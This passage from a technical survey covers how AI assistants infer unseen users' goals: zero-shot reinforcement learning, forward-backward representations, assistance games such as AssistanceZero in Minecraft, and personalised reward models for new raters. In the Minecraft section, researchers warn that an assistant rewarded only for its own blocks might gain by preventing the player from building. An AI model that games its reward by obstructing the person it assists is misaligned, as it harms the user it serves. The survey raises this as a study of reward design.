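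Later methods train one network on a stream of weight vectors, usually drawn evenly from all directions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) found that this even sampling harms performance. A simulated body can produce only certain combinations of features, so for most directions all policies earn nearly the same return. Averaged over directions, the variance in return between policies equals the total variance of their feature totals divided by d, the number of features. If the total variance stays the same, going from 50 features to 1,000 makes the variance in return twenty times smaller, and noise hides the remaining differences between policies. In the walker and cheetah simulations, the standard methods came close to failing completely at 750 and 1,000 features.

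Bendib and colleagues instead sampled stretches of recorded behaviour and, for each one, set the weights in the direction that would give it the highest score. Scores on unseen goals rose by 20% on average, and mixing evenly drawn goals back in generally lowered them. The test goals were movements such as walking, running and flipping. The researchers acknowledge that behaviour that is feasible but rare in the recordings may get too little training. The gain may therefore not extend to a person with an unusual goal.

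### Preparing for all rewards at once

Forward-backward (FB) representations need no hand-picked features. They learn features and policies together from recorded steps without rewards, and researchers call the result a behavioural foundation model. The method starts from the successor measure M, a table of a policy's occupancies (up to a constant factor) from every possible starting state-action pair. Multiplying M by the rewards R gives the policy's value for any reward function. But M has a row and a column for every state-action pair, and each policy has its own M.

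FB compresses the tables into short vectors. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) sets out the algebra:

M = Fᵀ B, so Q = M R = Fᵀ B R = Fᵀ z, with z = B R

F and B each hold d numbers per state-action pair, F for the pairs the agent may start from and B for the pairs it may reach. The product B R condenses a reward function into d numbers, z. During training, the algorithm draws many values of z, and for each one it trains a policy to choose the actions with the highest Fᵀ z. It also trains F and B to predict where that policy goes. Given a new reward function, the agent computes z and runs the matching policy without further learning. If the compression lost nothing, the matching policy would be optimal whatever the reward function.

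Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that lossless compression requires the vector length d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. A kitchen with 1,000 states and 10 actions would need vectors of 10,000 numbers, whereas Bendib and colleagues used 50 by default. With shorter vectors, some reward functions always produce arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values. Whether training converges is also an open question, because F and the policies depend on each other. In a world with three states and three actions, clear errors remained after 100,000 updates.

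Zheng and colleagues propose a simpler version, one-step FB, which predicts only where the policy that produced the recordings leads and then improves on that policy once. They compared it with FB and five other methods on rewards that none of the methods had used in pre-training. The table covers six of the ten domains. Scores in the first three are out of 1,000, and those in the last three are success rates in percent.

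| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best of the seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 378 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 645 |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Scene with several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 |

No method came close to performing well on every reward function. In the last three domains, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, and the best method there explicitly learns distances to goals.

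All these tests kept the environment fixed. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied both the environment and the reward in a small grid world. Behavioural foundation models adapted to new rewards in a fixed environment but failed across environments. Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to adapt over a few episodes, improved with more varied training but needed many reward functions before it generalised.

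### The states the agent must have seen

An agent that may have to serve any reward needs to know the whole environment. In reward-free exploration, the agent first explores without rewards, then receives a reward function and must compute a policy within ε of the best without exploring further. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave an algorithm that can do this for any number of reward functions from a single set of episodes. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, settled how many episodes are necessary. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the number is

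S² · A · H³ / ε² for any reward at all

S · A · H³ / ε² for a reward from a limited class fixed in advance

In an environment with 1,000 states, preparing for any reward function takes on the order of 1,000 times as many episodes as learning for one known in advance. A reward function chosen after exploration may depend on the transitions that the agent estimated badly.

Exploration also has to cover every state-action pair that any policy might visit. Ridel and Cohen describe an ideal exploration policy that maximises the sum of the logarithms of its visiting probabilities. A logarithm falls steeply near zero, so neglecting any reachable pair would sharply lower the sum. No other policy visits any pair at any step more than S · A · H times as often as this one does. This caps the concentrability coefficient for every policy, although with 100 states (S), 3 actions (A) and 12 steps (H) the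 cap is still 3,600. Steier describes this as coverage that the agent has to work for in advance, whereas an offline learner inherits its coverage from its data.

Structure in the transition probabilities can also reduce the number of episodes needed. If these probabilities are weighted sums of d known components, the algorithm in *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) needs a number of episodes that grows at most with the square of d and does not grow with the number of states. A library of trained goals grows exponentially with the number of features, so where such structure exists, learning the transition probabilities and planning for each new goal can take much less training than building the library.

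FB methods usually learn from a fixed dataset. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2025) trained them on maze data of varying size and quality. As the data got smaller and poorer, FB predicted higher values, although the resulting policies earned little. This happens because the algorithm estimates values for actions missing from the data, and no recorded outcome corrects an estimate that is too high. The policy then favours those actions. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward move from a maze dataset and tested policies for reaching two targets. After a million learning steps, FB reached neither. A conservative version, which lowers the value of actions absent from the data, reached both using the remaining moves. Its advantage over ordinary FB grew as the datasets shrank.

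Caution can't add states that are missing from the data, so *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) has the agent collect new steps where its predictions of which states it will visit are most uncertain. A developer who has only old records can't use this method.

### When the features miss what a person wants

The linear assumption allows any reward in principle, since one of the features could be the reward itself. In practice, developers fix the features before the new person arrives, or a network learns them from earlier tasks. If the person cares about something that no feature measures, least squares, the usual fitting method, finds the weights whose rewards are closest on average to the person's scores for a sample of states. Two people who differ only in the missing part get the same weights and therefore the same policy. More training goals don't help, as Bendib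 and colleagues note, because the features can't represent the difference. Developers can learn better features from many people's judgements, but these will cover only the ways those people differ.

The harm this does depends on the largest error, not the average one, so error-regret mismatch can occur here too. The argument behind the bound needs only δ, the largest difference between two rewards in any step. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) states the bound in that form, which also covers rewards outside the span of the features. If the fitted reward is within 0.02 of the true one everywhere and γ = 0.9, the best policy for the fitted reward loses at most 0.4.

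But suppose a diner is allergic to nuts and the true reward drops by 1 whenever a dish contains them. No feature records nuts, and one in a hundred scored states contains them. Least squares then leaves a mean squared error of at most 0.01, yet the assistant may still serve nuts every evening. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) argues that in FB methods, too, the weights that best reproduce the reward need not select the best available policy.

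Some wishes can't be written as a sum of rewards. A person may want variety, so the value of tonight's curry depends on how often the assistant makes it. If the state doesn't include past dinners, no fixed score for each dish can express this preference. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations* gives a case in which the best policy is to choose uniformly at random, and standard FB may fail to find it even when its representations are exact.

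Finally, a new person has to communicate the reward somehow. Bendib and colleagues revealed the rewards of 5,120 random states for each test goal. A diner who scored one dish every evening would need 14 years to provide that many scores. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that direct feedback from users doesn't come as a dataset of states and their rewards. Its agent instead tries out its policies and learns from the rewards it receives.

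## Inferring an unseen person's goal from their actions

Few people will score thousands of kitchen states to tell an assistant what they want, but their actions as they cook show what they are making. Someone who puts flour and a rolling pin on the table is more likely to be baking than making soup. An assistant can narrow down the goal by watching the person work, and can start helping before it is certain.

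### The game from the assistant's side

In the assistance games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and an assistant see each other's actions at every step. They share a reward that depends on a parameter θ, which only the person knows. Learning θ helps the assistant get more reward, so designers don't need to add a separate reward for watching the person or asking questions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the best pair of policies by imagining a coordinator who instructs both players. The coordinator solves a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the world state and θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the coordinator doesn't know θ either, so it has to give the person a rule with one action for each possible θ. With ten recipes and five possible actions, the coordinator chooses among 5¹⁰ such rules, almost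 ten million, at every step.

The problem shrinks if we take the person's policy as given. Let π_H(a | s, θ) be the probability that a person who wants θ takes action a in state s. The person then becomes part of the environment, and the assistant alone faces a POMDP in which θ is the hidden part. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call this the assistance POMDP. To act well in it, the assistant needs only the current state and its belief b(θ), the probability it gives to each goal. When the person takes action a, Bayes' rule updates the belief, with the sum running over all goals θ′:

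new b(θ) = b(θ) · π_H(a | s, θ) / Σ b(θ′) · π_H(a | s, θ′)

The update needs π_H because the same action can mean different things from different people. In an example from the 2016 paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. A person with θ = 0.51 who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to ignore it learns only that θ is above 0.5. If all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to this person. If the person had instead made one of each, their own items would have been worth 0.02 less, but a robot that understood the hint would have made 50 of each, worth 50. Two paperclips therefore indicate a much stronger preference when the person is teaching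 the robot than when they are ignoring it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that the change in the robot's belief depends on the person's entire policy as well as on the action it observes.

### The training distribution as a prior

For an assistant trained by reinforcement learning, the training episodes take the place of an explicit list of goals and their probabilities. Among episodes in which the same things have happened so far, each goal occurs in proportion to how common it is in training, multiplied by how likely people with that goal are to act this way. These proportions match the posterior that Bayes' rule gives when the training distribution is the prior. The action with the highest average return across these episodes is therefore the best action for that posterior, and a perfectly trained assistant treats every new user as another draw from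 its training users.

If a goal never occurred in training, its prior probability is zero, and its posterior probability is also zero because zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero. Suppose that 90% of training users made soup, 10% made curry and nobody made pie. A new user is making a pie. Each of this user's actions, such as fetching flour, a rolling pin or a pie dish, has a probability of 0.8 for someone making pie, 0.04 for curry and 0.02 for soup. The table gives the assistant's beliefs as percentages. The last column shows what its belief in pie would be if one in 1,000 training users had made one.

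| Actions seen | Soup | Curry | Pie | Pie, if 1 in 1,000 made it in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 82 | 18 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 69 | 31 | 0 | 55 |
| 3 | 53 | 47 | 0 | 97 |
| 10 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 100 |

After ten actions, the assistant assigns a 99% probability to curry, because a rolling pin is slightly less surprising if the person is making curry than if they are making soup. Further evidence only increases the probability it assigns to this wrong goal.

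One pie-maker per thousand training users would have prevented this. Even with one per million, the assistant would need to observe only two more actions to be similarly confident. The delay grows with the logarithm of a goal's rarity, whereas the coverage ratio grows in proportion to the rarity. An ideal Bayesian assistant can therefore help people whose goals were very rare in training, as long as their actions are informative. A real assistant may never have been trained on such a goal, because a one-in-a-million goal has a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 episodes.

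An inaccurate π_H can do the same harm. If the assistant assumes that people never make mistakes, it permanently rules out the user's true goal the first time they reach for the wrong jar.

A neural network can give a goal that is missing from its training data a probability above zero, because it predicts goals from features that many goals share. For example, a network that has learnt that flour and rolling pins are used to make pastry may give pie some probability, even if nobody makes a pie in its training data. Experiments are needed to measure how much this helps.

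### Building houses in Minecraft

Before 2025, experiments with assistance games had used fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a player builds a house out of ten types of block (one of them air) in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Only the player can see a transparent blueprint of the house. Both the player and the assistant can move, place blocks and break them, and they share a reward of +1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one. The goals are houses that participants in an earlier study, CraftAssist, had designed when asked to build any house they liked. The researchers scaled many down to fit the grid and kept separate sets for training and testing.

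The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, alongside a simulated player that imitated recordings of people. The assistant easily learnt to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but learnt to do almost nothing when it couldn't. Most early guesses about where a block belongs are wrong and lose a point, and the shared reward also varies with the player's actions, so the assistant mostly learns from this noisy reward that placing and breaking blocks loses points. It became slightly useful when the researchers gave it extra training on choosing the right block type and rewarded it only for its own blocks. But they warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the player from building.

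Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which had reached superhuman play in Go and chess. A single network with memory reads everything that has happened in the episode and has four outputs, or heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for every location in the grid, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
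- The player head predicts the player's next action.

AlphaZero plans by tree search, which simulates sequences of moves. The search requires the result and reward of each move, but here both depend on the hidden house, so AssistanceZero predicts them. Before each action in training, it runs 100 simulations from the current situation. Each simulation tries assistant actions that look good or that earlier simulations have seldom tried, and samples the player's actions from the player head's predictions. It estimates the reward for each change to the building by averaging over the goal head's probabilities. When a simulation reaches a situation that no earlier one has reached, the value head estimates the remaining reward. The assistant then favours the actions tried most often in the simulations.

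After each round of play, the policy head learns to copy the search's choices, and the value head learns to predict the rewards that followed. The goal head learns from the true blueprint, which the simulator has even though the assistant can't see it. This gives the goal head a correct answer for every location at every step, whereas PPO has to learn about the house from a few noisy points. Adding a similar prediction task to PPO didn't help, which suggests that predicting the house helps only if the assistant also uses the prediction to plan.

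The table gives averages over 1,000 episodes with test houses and the imitation player.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Player's place and break actions | Built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO, best version | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |

On houses it had never seen, AssistanceZero did just over a quarter of the building and saved the player a fifth of the work. Its share was about the same (27.3%) with the search switched off during the test, so the network had learned from the search in training and no longer needed it. A version without memory built nothing useful, as expected, since the evidence about the goal is spread over the whole episode. The goal head also tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers penalised it for moving far from its earlier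 predictions. In a smaller test, the assistant did 25% of the building with this penalty and 18% without it.

### Simulated players and real ones

The assistant's inferences depend on the player it trains with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight players. Two learnt to build by reinforcement learning alone, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three learnt to imitate people from recordings of 18 episodes with five participants. One used the nine episodes in which people built alone, one used the nine in which an experienced player helped them, and one used all 18. The last three used a method called piKL, which added tree search to each of the imitations to find rewarding actions among those a person would plausibly take. In the table, prediction error is the cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone, and lower is better.

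| Player | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.2 | 99 |
| AlphaZero | 6.9 | 100 |
| Imitation (three versions) | 1.9 to 2.1 | 30 to 41 |
| Imitation with search (three versions) | 2.0 to 2.3 | 66 to 75 |
| Real people | – | 80 |

The reward-driven players built much faster than people and behaved little like them. The imitators predicted single actions best, but their small errors accumulated and they fell behind. Imitation with search predicted almost as well and built at nearly human speed. The researchers then trained an assistant with each player and tested each assistant with all eight players. Assistants trained with the two reward-driven players did worst overall, and those trained with imitation and search did best.

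The remaining tests used the search player based on all 18 recordings. Alone, it needed 245 actions per house, and with AssistanceZero it needed 179. Another assistant was trained the way language models usually are. It first learnt to predict the actions of simulated players in 10,000 episodes without seeing the blueprint, and then learnt to imitate the experienced helper (supervised fine-tuning). It built 3% of the house, and the player still needed 241 actions. But it had only nine episodes of one person's help to imitate, so this result is weak evidence about fine-tuning with plentiful data. The researchers left out a comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback because raters could hardly judge single actions, such as a step to the left.

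Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each was given a different test house and built it five times, first for practice and then in four conditions whose order varied between participants: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They weren't told which helper they had. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learnt from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed the others. The only human data used in training was recordings of five people, so the result with 16 is encouraging, though all 16 did the same kind of task as those five.

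### Why so few houses were enough

AssistanceZero only has to tell apart the houses that people design, which have floors, straight walls and roofs. Nearly all of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals are random arrangements of blocks that nobody would want. The fraction of possible goals it encountered in training is therefore a misleading measure of coverage. It trained for about 8.2 million steps, so that fraction would be below one in 10³⁹³ even if every step had involved a different house.

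The network also applies the same filters at every location, so what it learns about continuing a wall in one corner holds in the others. A new house is mostly a new combination of familiar parts, and each training house provides hundreds of examples of which block goes next to which. The bound for successor features instead depends on distances between whole goals, and would require an extremely large number of training houses.

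The reward also helps because it is counted block by block. An assistant that is right about the walls but unsure about the decorations can build the walls and wait, and it can dig the foundation with hardly any knowledge of the goal. A task that rewarded only a completely correct result would give no credit for this partial progress. Laidlaw and colleagues report no test with fewer training houses, so how much each of these causes contributes can only be inferred.

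The test houses came from the same dataset as the training houses, and the grid, block types and task were the same. So P and Q in the coverage ratio were nearly the same distribution, and the assistant's prior was about right. The experiment shows that a sample of goals can represent the distribution it came from, even when that distribution is very large. It doesn't test how the assistant handles a player who wants to build a bridge or a statue. That player might be in the pie-maker's position, with an assistant that interprets each new block as part of an unusual house.

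In an earlier study, *MARLUI*, Langerak, Christen and colleagues (2022) did vary the share of goals used in training. They trained an assistant to rearrange a toolbar in virtual reality. The user dresses a game character, which has five attributes with three options each, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible characters. The toolbar has only three slots, and the assistant fills them with the items it predicts the user will need next. The researchers trained a simulated user alongside the assistant instead of recording people, and used psychological models to set how long each choice and hand movement takes. Both received the same reward, but only the simulated user was given the target character.

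Training the simulated user and the toolbar on about half of the 243 characters was enough for them to complete as large a share of tasks across all 243 as after training on the full set. Because the simulated user's training was restricted too, failures with smaller samples may have come from a simulated user that couldn't dress an unfamiliar character. The test set also contained the training characters, and Langerak and colleagues caution that seen and unseen goals came from one distribution.

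Training has to cover the parts of goals and the ways they combine, and in both studies a modest number of goals did that. With about 120 of the 243 characters, each pair of options from different attributes (say, red shoes with a blue shirt) appears 13 times on average, so only the full combination is new in an unseen character. With ten attributes instead of five, there would be 59,049 characters, but 120 of them would still show each pair about 13 times. The result with 120 characters therefore gives no reason to think that assistants generally need to train on half of all goals.

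Twelve people also tried the toolbar. They needed 4.2 actions per character, compared with 6.2 on a fixed toolbar. This was about the same as with two assistants trained on more than 3,000 recorded interactions. They weren't any faster than on the fixed toolbar, possibly because people learn where things are on a toolbar that never changes.

### Language models as assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch an assistance game for chat. The actions are messages, and θ is a written description of a task. One language model plays the user, and another judges at the end whether the assistant accomplished the task. Because the reward comes at the end of the conversation and depends on the hidden description, the assistant would earn more reward by asking questions. For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the user can't see, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs the user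 would miss.

Several projects now train language models in a similar way. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to ask about a hidden intent, and rewards it according to how much of the intent it can recover after a set number of answers. A second version faces an unknown time limit, which should teach it to ask the most valuable questions first. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) rewards success at the task and subtracts a penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages. Using a language model to play the user makes this training practical, but an assistant trained that way may fail with real people, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*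 (2026) makes its tests slightly more realistic by giving the assistant a user model that differs from the simulator it faces.

A language model can also supply the prior over goals. The text it learned from describes far more goals than anyone could list, so it can propose one that no training episode contained. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed θ with a set of goals in plain English that grows and shrinks during the conversation. For example, "buy cake ingredients" may become "vanilla cake for 12" and later gain "no dairy". The method uses no reinforcement learning. It prompts a language model to propose candidate goals, discard unlikely ones and compare the rest in pairs, then keeps those that win most often.

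Ma and colleagues also tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When they included the right answer among the candidates, the pairwise comparison picked it every time, while asking a model for the likeliest candidate, or for a probability for each, succeeded 56 to 63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison fell to 33%, no better than the other methods. They don't report how often the right answer was missing from the generated candidates, so part of the drop may have other causes. But the result fits the pie example, since no ranking method can choose a goal that isn't on the list. In full conversations about shopping, household tasks and programming, at least one version of the method matched or beat assistants that kept no list of goals, although language models simulated the users and scored the conversations.

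Inferring a user's goal assumes that the user already has one. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) addresses people who are still deciding what they want. Its simulated user forms an intent by reacting to what the assistant shows it, and the assistant is rewarded for helping it do so. The paper reports improvements in three domains that carried over to unseen domains and to real users.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment rather than infer their goal. Empowerment is roughly how much the user's next actions influence what happens afterwards. The assistant writes the routine code and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. This led to more correct solutions with a simulated programmer, and programmers in a user study preferred the assistant to a baseline. Such an assistant needs no prior over goals, but the user must do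 all the work that depends on the goal.

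## How many people must give feedback before a reward model fits a stranger

In the Minecraft game, every block could be scored against the blueprint during training. Most chat requests have no correct answer to score against, so developers use a reward model fitted to raters' comparisons of answers. Most of the assistant's users were not among those raters. A developer who can pay for 10,000 comparisons has to decide how many people to ask and how many comparisons each should make.

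### New prompts and new people

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two abilities of a reward model. Intra-user generalisation means predicting known raters' choices on new prompts and answers. Inter-user generalisation means predicting the choices of anyone in the population, including people who gave no feedback during training. A reward model with separate scores for each of its 100 raters could predict those raters' choices on new prompts very well but be unable to predict anyone else's.

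The usual reward model doesn't account for who is judging, which limits its accuracy when people disagree. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that always picks the majority's answer is wrong for 49% of people. Choosing at random in those proportions is wrong for each person about half the time. A model that could tell the two groups apart could be right for everyone. But a more flexible model generally takes more data to fit, so a single model shared by everyone is better if they all agree.

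### Why more comparisons from the same raters stop helping

Suppose m raters each judge n pairs of answers. We want to know how far a reward model's average loss on these comparisons can be from its average loss over the whole population. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer the person chose, and Barreto and colleagues cap and rescale it to between 0 and 1. Some of a person's choices are harder to predict than others, which gives the loss a within-person variance V_w. The model also predicts some people better than others, which gives a between-person variance V_b.

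Now average each rater's n losses into one number. The differences between a person's easy and hard comparisons partly cancel, so their variance falls to V_w/n. The differences between people don't cancel, because all n comparisons come from the same person. If the model predicts someone badly, asking them more questions doesn't make them more typical. Averaging over m independent raters then divides both parts by m:

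variance of the training loss = (V_w / n + V_b) / m

Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent, bounded quantities, turns this variance into a limit on the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training loss and the population loss differ by at most

ε = [g + √(g² + 18 · g · m · (V_w / n + V_b))] / (3m), where g = ln(2/δ)

The table works this out for δ = 0.05, V_w = 0.05 and V_b = 0.02.

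| Raters | Comparisons from each | Total comparisons | Limit on the error (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.053 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.007 |

With 100 raters, going from 100 comparisons each to infinitely many lowers the limit only from 0.0531 to 0.0526. Collecting 10,000 comparisons from 10,000 people instead of 100 makes the limit seven times smaller. By the same formula, 230 people who make one comparison each give the same limit as 100 people who make 100 each.

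### What the guarantee rests on

The most important assumption is that the raters are a random sample of the users, and that both groups have the same mix of prompts and answers. Recruiting ten thousand raters through one website reduces the error for people like that website's users. For a different population, the average loss can grow by a factor of up to the coverage ratio, so there is no guarantee if the raters include nobody from some group of users. Even with the right population, ε describes only the average loss, and the losses may fall mostly on a few people.

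The formula also applies only to a model chosen before anyone collected the comparisons. Training picks the model that fits the comparisons best, so its training loss is misleadingly low. A second result from Barreto and colleagues covers a choice among N models. It replaces g with ln(2N/δ) and doubles ε, which then limits how much worse the chosen model can be than the best of the N. With a million models and the same variances, the limit is about 0.32 for 100 raters with 100 comparisons each and 0.03 for 10,000 raters with one each. A neural network has so many distinguishable settings that the general version gives no usable number, but it still shows that the number of raters matters more than the number of comparisons from each.

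Collecting only one comparison per rater also can't show how one person's choices are related, which a model has to learn if it is to adapt to strangers. Barreto and colleagues apply their bound to adaptation by treating it as part of the model. Some of a rater's comparisons are used to fit the model to that rater, and the others to measure the loss. If fitting takes ten comparisons and the variances stay the same, the best use of 10,000 comparisons is about 15 from each of 667 raters, ten for fitting and five for measuring, which gives a limit of about 0.020. A developer who wants an adaptive model should therefore ask hundreds of people for a modest number of comparisons each.

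### Shared features, personal weights

The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues scores an answer by the same kind of weighted sum as successor features, φ · w. A language model learns the features φ from the raters' comparisons, so nobody picks them by hand. It also learns a separate list of weights w for each rater. The only addition to ordinary data collection is an anonymous label that shows which comparisons came from the same person.

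For a stranger, the features φ stay fixed and the model has to learn only the weights w. The probability that the person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(w · (φ₁ − φ₂)). If a diner's weights are 2 for heat and −1 for each dirty pan, and one dish is a unit hotter but dirties one more pan, that dish leads by one point and the diner prefers it 73% of the time. Learning the weights from recorded choices is logistic regression, a standard problem in which any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. A few dozen choices can be enough when there are few features, but a model with too few can't express how people differ. With too many, it can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, whose features may not suit anyone else.

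The main experiments used artificial raters so that the researchers could control how much the raters disagreed. The researchers defined 13 measurable traits of an answer, such as its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater either liked or disliked each trait, so there were 2¹³ = 8,192 possible raters. The raters judged about 61,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, always choosing the answer with the higher total score across the traits. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on these choices, without giving it the 13 traits, and tested it on 500 new raters.

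Accuracy on the new raters rose with the number of training raters, as the theory predicts. With at least 32 learned features, the model's accuracy hardly fell even when raters disagreed as much as possible. Thirty comparisons from a new rater were enough for good predictions, and ten gave an accuracy of about 70%. If each trait is equally likely to be liked or disliked, ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 of the 8,192 possible raters, so the model reached 70% without enough information to identify the rater exactly.

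The alternatives did worse with the same ten comparisons. Refitting only the last layer of a standard reward model didn't improve it. The features it had learned from pooled comparisons apparently didn't capture how raters differ, which is why the labels matter. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with the ten comparisons in their prompts. In another test, the reward-feature model was given 30 comparisons from each new rater, then it and a shared reward model each picked the best of up to 40 candidate answers. The new raters preferred the reward-feature model's choices more often, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates.

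These results show that the method can recover preferences of the kind it assumes. The new raters came from the same distribution as the training raters and had new combinations of tastes for the same 13 traits. None of them cared about any other trait or contradicted themselves.

### Six other ways to fit a stranger

Other methods also learn something shared from many people and something small from each new person:

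- VPL (variational preference learning) turns a person's earlier comparisons into a probability distribution over short codes, and the reward model takes such a code as an extra input.
- PAL describes each person as a mixture of a few typical users, or prototypes.
- LoRe and PReF use the same weighted sum as the reward-feature model. LoRe stands for a low-rank model, meaning that a few base reward functions have to account for everyone's preferences. PReF also selects the comparisons that would reveal most about a new person.
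- Meta reward modelling (MRM), which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One Adapts to Any*, trains the starting weights as well. For each training user, it takes one fitting step on a tenth of their comparisons, measures the error on the rest, and adjusts the starting weights and the base functions to reduce that error. Users with large errors count for more.
- Variational reward factorisation (VRF), from Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represents a person as a probability distribution that narrows as comparisons accumulate. Training gives less influence to comparisons on which the base functions that suit the person disagree.
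- Test-time training changes some of the reward model's own parameters for each person, by one fixed step per comparison.

Cai et al. and Lee et al. tested several of these methods on strangers, meaning people left out of training. Two of the three datasets contain real people's judgements. In PRISM, people judged answers from their own conversations with language models. Cai et al. used 1,287 of these people, with about six conversations each. In Reddit TLDR, annotators chose between two summaries of a post, and 40 annotators had made enough comparisons to be included. Half of the people in each of these two datasets were treated as strangers. The third dataset, PersonalLLM, has simulated users, each a different combination of existing reward models. The table gives the percentage of strangers' choices that each method predicted correctly. The Reddit TLDR results use 150 comparisons per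 training rater, and the PersonalLLM results use the most diverse users.

| Method | PRISM, Cai and colleagues | Reddit TLDR, Cai and colleagues | PRISM, Lee and colleagues | Reddit TLDR, Lee and colleagues | PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 64.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 90.5 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.9 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 86.9 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 66.7 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 89.3 |
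| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.8 | 59.7 | 61.0 | 88.6 |
| MRM | 64.9 | 69.5 | – | – | – |
| VRF | – | – | 61.6 | 62.4 | 95.1 |

With real people, no method beat the shared model by more than two points, and several did worse. The shared model scored four points higher on PRISM and almost eight points higher on Reddit TLDR in Cai and colleagues' tests than in Lee and colleagues'. This is probably because Cai and colleagues started from an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, while Lee and colleagues trained one with 0.6 billion parameters. On this evidence, a better base model improves the fit to strangers more than any of these ways of adapting to them.

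Most methods were about as accurate for strangers as for training users. LoRe, for example, scored 63.0% for PRISM users it had trained on and 63.1% for strangers. The small gains over the shared model suggest that the scores were similar mainly because the methods learned almost nothing about individuals, rather than because of successful inter-user generalisation. PReF did learn a lot about its training users on PersonalLLM, predicting 94.4% of their choices, but it predicted only 81.1% of strangers' choices, nine points below the shared model.

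Without training the starting weights, MRM's accuracy for unseen PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, the same as LoRe's, which suggests that this step helps. Using more than two base functions didn't help. Either the differences between PRISM users that these methods can detect are very simple, or a handful of conversations per person is too little to reveal more.

MRM predicted only 38% of choices correctly for the tenth of PRISM strangers it predicted worst, which is worse than guessing at random. Part of this is chance, because each person was tested on few comparisons. If MRM had a 65% chance of predicting any person's choice correctly, and each person had twelve test comparisons, the worst tenth would still score about 40%. We therefore can't conclude from the 38% that the model gets a tenth of people's tastes backwards, although it may do so for some.

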